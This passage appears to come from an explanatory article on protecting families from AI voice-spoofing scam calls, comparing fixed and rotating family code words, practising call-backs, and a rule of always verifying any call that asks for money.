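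No experiment seems to have compared frightened people with and without a password, and an ethics board would be unlikely to approve a realistic one. Practice is still a sensible precaution. The Spokesman-Review's *Should you have a family ‘safe word’ against AI voice-spoofing scams?* describes how Dan Woods, a security executive, rehearsed a code word with his daughters. Eden recommends making the check a habit in ordinary calls. That suits a rotating code, because each code expires, but every use of a fixed word gives somebody another chance to overhear it.

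A family can practise calling back as often as it likes, because doing so doesn't expose a secret. They can also agree on when to call back. One expert told Germain that he would ask his wife for their password if she said she had been in an accident and needed money, but not if she wanted milk. With a rule like that, Ben doesn't have to decide whether the caller sounds suspicious, because the request for money is reason enough to check. If he is too frightened to hang up, he can write Anna's name on a piece of paper and hand it to someone who can call her on another phone.
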